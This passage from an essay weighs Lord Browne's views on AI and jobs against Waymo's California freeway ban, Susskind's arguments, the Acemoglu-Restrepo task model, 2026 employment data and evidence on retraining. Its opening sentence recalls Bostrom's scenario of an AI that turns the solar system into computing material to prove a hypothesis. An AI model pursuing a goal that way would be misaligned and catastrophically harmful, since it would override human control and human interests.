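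Bostrom, whose warning Browne drew on, imagined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* an AI that is asked to prove this same hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing material to do it. Claude helped find the proof without any such disaster, which is mildly reassuring, but a mathematician was directing the work, and Bostrom was worried about a far more powerful system acting alone. Williams also raises the possibility that this ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

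Waymo's driverless taxis are a more direct test of what narrow AI can do to a job. In 2019 Browne wrote that self-driving cars were "beginning to navigate city streets". By November 2026 Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), or 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The software is not a general intelligence, but it does all of a driver's work on the trips it makes.

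Waymo's driverless cars showed their limits on California's freeways when three drove into an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". No cars collided and nobody was hurt, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

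Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, its second such halt of the year. It also issued two safety recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over places where people direct traffic by hand, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

Browne's call for controllable systems and regulation looks sensible here. The state could order the cars off the freeways, and Waymo has to show that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return. Earlier restrictions did not prevent the Burlingame incident, but the regulator could act without settling whether the cars were intelligent.

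The case is less reassuring for drivers. People are better at handling unusual situations such as roadworks and police roadblocks, but every taxi would still need a driver only if these came up on every trip. Most trips don't involve them, and a company can keep its cars away from the roads where they fail. After the ban, Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers through city streets without drivers.

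## Pessimists about work, recent evidence, and the case for retraining

Browne could tell a taxi driver who loses her job to Waymo that earlier machines created work as well as destroying it. Daniel Susskind, an economist and professor of business at Gresham College in London, would agree, but he is less sure that people will do the work that future machines create.

In *A World Without Work*, a lecture that shares its title with his 2020 book, Susskind (2026) describes two opposing forces. A machine substitutes for people when it takes over a task, and it complements them when it raises demand for their work on other tasks. People who predicted mass unemployment in the past noticed the substituting force but underestimated the complementing one, so Susskind and Browne agree that the alarm of the 1960s was mistaken. But the complementing force only helps workers while they are still better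 than machines at the tasks where demand is growing. Susskind thinks people may lose that advantage in one task after another, until there is not enough work for everyone. Browne's doubts about AGI don't rule this out, because it could happen without any single machine that can do everything.

British farming shows how this can happen in one industry. According to *A brave new workless world*, a strategy+business review of Susskind's book, farm output has risen almost fivefold in 150 years while the number of farm workers has fallen. People wanted more food, and machines did the extra work. But the families who left the land found jobs in factories and offices. For employment to fall in the same way across the whole economy, machines would also have to take over the work that displaced people usually move to.

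### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have a model that makes the disagreement more precise. It treats production as a set of tasks instead of a set of occupations, as *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) explains, and firms divide the tasks between people and machines according to what each does best for the money. In the simplest version, where every task accounts for the same share of spending:

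total pay = value of output × share of tasks that people do

Automation affects total pay in two ways. It displaces labour, which lowers the share of tasks people do, and it makes production cheaper, which raises output. New tasks can restore that share if people do them.

Suppose people do 60 tasks out of 100 and machines take over 12 of them. Their share falls from 60 per cent to 48 per cent, and output has to grow by a quarter to keep total pay where it was. If people then take on 12 new tasks that replace old ones done by machines, their share returns to 60 per cent and they still benefit from the higher output. If machines take the new tasks too, people's share stays at 48 per cent.

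By the same arithmetic, output has to grow more to offset each further loss of tasks as machines do more. When people do only 24 tasks and lose another 12, output has to double to keep their total pay the same. This is one way to understand why Susskind expects growth to stop protecting workers eventually, even though it has protected them so far. The formula gives total pay, not the number of jobs, so a fall could mean fewer jobs, lower wages or both.

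Browne relies on both effects that help workers, higher output and new tasks. In his Ford example, output rose because cheaper cars attracted enough buyers to keep the factories hiring. His broader claim that automation creates more jobs than it destroys also depends on new tasks, and Autor's research on new work supports him on that point. But the claim requires people to do those tasks, and past experience can't guarantee that they will if machines become able to learn new tasks as quickly as people do.

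Acemoglu and Restrepo offer one reason to expect that people will get the new tasks. When automation puts people out of work, labour becomes cheaper, which gives firms more reason to invent tasks for people. Frank Diana's blog summary of Susskind's book, *A World Without Work* (2020), gives both this argument and a reply to it: people may one day compare with machines as badly as horses do now, in which case cheap labour would not help much.

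Economists might correctly object that people can find work without being better than machines at anything. If computing power and robots are scarce, firms will use them where they have the biggest advantage and leave the rest to people. But wages could still fall below what people need to live on. A horse can still pull a cart, but almost nobody pays for this because the work is worth less than the horse's feed. The objection therefore addresses the fear of unemployment better than the fear of poverty. Some work may also survive because customers want a person to do it, such as comforting the dying or playing football, but these jobs seem unlikely to employ most of a country.

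Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, has a different worry, that employment could look healthy while the work does little for human welfare. In *Capitalism in the age of robots*, Turner (2018) expects almost all of today's work to be automatable within 50 to 100 years but thinks most people in 2100 will probably still work for an income. He expects many of them to be in badly paid service jobs, or in competitive work where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as a legal dispute.

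In 2013 Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. This is the best-known number in the debate, but it is now mainly of historical interest. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not and used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. In 2016 researchers working for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, looked instead at the tasks that individual workers did and put the American figure at 9 per cent. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) argues that the choice of statistical model determines what such forecasts show. American employment kept growing until the pandemic and recovered after it. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could technically do, not how many jobs would go, so this doesn't refute them, but it is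 a good reason not to treat exposure to a technology as a prediction of unemployment.

### What employment records show in 2026

Economists now have several years of data since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Most of them compare AI-exposed occupations, where current AI can perform or speed up many of the tasks, with less exposed ones.

The most detailed evidence comes from the American payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

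Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left employment in the exposed occupations 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers. The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay hardly changed.

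Employment of the whole age group in the sample fell by only about 2 per cent, so the 19 per cent gap doesn't mean that AI destroyed that share of young people's jobs. A graduate who becomes a care worker instead of a programmer still has a job, but she widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in programming and raising it in care work.

Some details point to AI as a cause. The researchers used records of what people ask the AI model Claude to do, and found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where AI takes over tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use AI to help with their work. The gap remains when technology companies and computer occupations are excluded, and after adjustments for remote work and for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

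Other details are less convincing. The gap shrinks when the researchers adjust for how much education an occupation requires, and exposed occupations were already on a somewhat different path before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain. This makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of ADP's clients, although different datasets can share the same confounding causes.

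Studying a fixed set of firms also makes it harder to test Browne's view, because it leaves out companies that started after 2021, and new work often begins in new companies. The results hold when firms can enter and leave the sample, but the researchers warn that ADP's clients may not represent new businesses well.

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, looked at white-collar work, a much broader category. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) find that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have about 33.4 million if they had kept growing at the 2005 to 2019 rate. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups write that the missing workers are "not being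 hired in the first place", rather than being laid off.

The 700,000 is an observed fall, whereas the 1.5 million depends on the trend assumed for office employment after 2019. If employment would have grown more slowly anyway, the shortfall is smaller. The report's researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Their evidence from job advertisements is somewhat more specific. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed across the wider economy. That fits the ADP results, but industries that adopt AI differ from the rest in many other ways.

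The French evidence is more mixed. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts ended too, and firms that reported using AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms.

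These findings are consistent, because a firm whose staff stay has fewer posts to fill and can hire less without shrinking. Young people looking for a first job are still worse off. The comparison between firms also does not show that AI is harmless to employment, because firms that adopt it early may be growing faster for other reasons, and that growth could hide jobs lost to automation.

The Canadian evidence is more reassuring for Browne. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study from January, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not separate the effect of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. A second Statistics Canada study followed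 in November. According to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), young Canadians were finding it harder to get work, but AI was not necessarily the reason. Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. If hiring fell regardless of exposure, something other than AI probably caused much of the decline, although AI could still have made it worse in particular occupations.

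Browne's expectation that automation would not cause mass unemployment has held up so far, but so has Susskind's view, since he places the general shortage of work further in the future. In an earlier lecture, *Automation Anxiety* (2025), Susskind said there were few signs of AI changing the number of jobs dramatically, but he saw signs of harm to the pay, quality and status of work, as in the Industrial Revolution. Employment records also lag behind the technology, because firms take time to reorganise around it, and the ADP data stop in June 2026.

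### What Browne has said about education

A fall in entry-level hiring matters for Browne's argument, which relies on people being able to learn new kinds of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace codified knowledge, which can be written down and is mostly what formal education teaches, while complementing the judgement that experienced staff have gained on the job. If so, more education of the usual kind could leave graduates competing with AI, with fewer junior jobs in which to gain the experience that protects their older colleagues.

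Browne hasn't addressed this problem, and his remarks on education mostly concern the supply of engineers. He complained to Marsh that too few British chief executives had engineering backgrounds and said, without giving a source, that more than half of those in the S&P, the index of large American companies, had one. He argued that leaders who understand the engineering have a better idea of where the risks are and how to control them. This advice is about who should run companies and would do little to help a bookkeeper who has lost their job.

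He also thinks on a timescale longer than most careers. When asked how Britain might produce its own Apple or Facebook, he compared it to growing a lawn and said, "Sow the seeds, come back 50 years later."

Browne discussed the book on BBC Radio 4 with Kate Bell of the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, and Antony Jenkins, a technology executive who also chaired the Institute for Apprenticeships. *Engineering our way to better lives*, an account from Jenkins's company, 10x Banking, quotes Jenkins's call to think about "how we skill our workforce" so that Britain can lead the new industrial revolution. His remarks are easily mistaken for Browne's, but the account does not quote Browne.

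In *The Solution To Big Tech Problems Is More Engineering, Not Less* (Forbes India, 2019), whose title repeats his usual remedy, Browne explains how data can improve medicine, traffic control and manufacturing. His 2010 review of university funding recommended lifting the cap on tuition fees in England, with graduates repaying their loans once they earned enough, and extending those loans to part-time students. Part-time loans could help adults who want to change career, although Browne was not writing about automation.

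Browne did not set out a retraining scheme at Columbia, in Marsh's interview or in his Scientific American essay. He did not say who would pay for one, how people would live while they studied, or what they would train for. His case against slowing technology down depends on remedies that he has mostly left other people to design.

### What retraining can repair

Susskind distinguishes two kinds of technological unemployment. In frictional unemployment, there is enough work, but people can't take it because they have the wrong skills, live in the wrong place or feel that the available jobs don't fit their identity. In structural unemployment, there isn't enough work for people to do.

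Retraining is a remedy for the first of these mismatches. Suppose 100 former clerks are looking for work in a town with 100 vacancies for nurses. A good nursing course could in principle get all of them into jobs. It would not help if the vacancies were 300 miles away and the clerks had to stay to look after their parents. Some clerks might also refuse to become nurses. If the town has only 60 vacancies of any kind, 40 people will be out of work however good the course is. A few employers might expand if training made skilled workers easier to find, but training can't be the main answer to a lack of demand for human labour.

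Even where there is enough work, many people would need a lot of training to get it. In *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey expects the American economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, much as Browne would. But it also estimates that about 11 million workers (the range is 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations, and that only about one in seven could move into growing work with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, and many of the declining ones are badly paid, so the people who most need a long course are often the least able to afford one. These are projections that depend on how fast firms adopt AI, and they are not based on observing people who have retrained.

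*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on the results of training. It uses records of more than 1.6 million training spells in American public programmes between 2012 and 2023 to compare people who trained with similar people who only received help finding a job. Training raised the earnings of workers from AI-exposed occupations, but by about 25 per cent less than it did for workers from less exposed ones. Exposed workers who trained for jobs that make heavy use of AI gained 29 per cent less than those who chose more general training, so sending everyone on an AI course is probably not the best use of the money.

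The comparison wasn't randomised, and people who sign up for a long course may be more determined than those who don't, which would make the training look more effective than it was. Nearly all the data also predate the wide use of generative AI. The most relevant finding for Browne is that the gains came from the later years, when employers were short of workers. Retraining therefore seems to work best when jobs are plentiful and displaced people need it least.

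Retraining may also put people in the wrong part of the labour market. A clerk of 45 who retrains as a programmer becomes a junior programmer, and firms have been cutting back on juniors. The ADP figures are for people in their early twenties, so they don't show whether employers treat older beginners the same way. Her years of office experience might help, or an employer might prefer to give the beginner's work to AI.

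Turner thinks better skills cannot solve rising inequality, though he still wants excellent education for people's lives as citizens and to keep social mobility from collapsing. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would use some of the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Irwin and Brown report that he prefers this to compensating people in cash for lost work, because workers can bargain for better pay when employers compete for them. His proposal would raise the number of jobs, which retraining alone can't do, but it relies on governments being able to tax the gains. Browne's suggestion of a 17-and-a-half-hour week would be another response to a general shortage of jobs, but it requires higher hourly pay, which workers would struggle to win from employers who needed them less and less.
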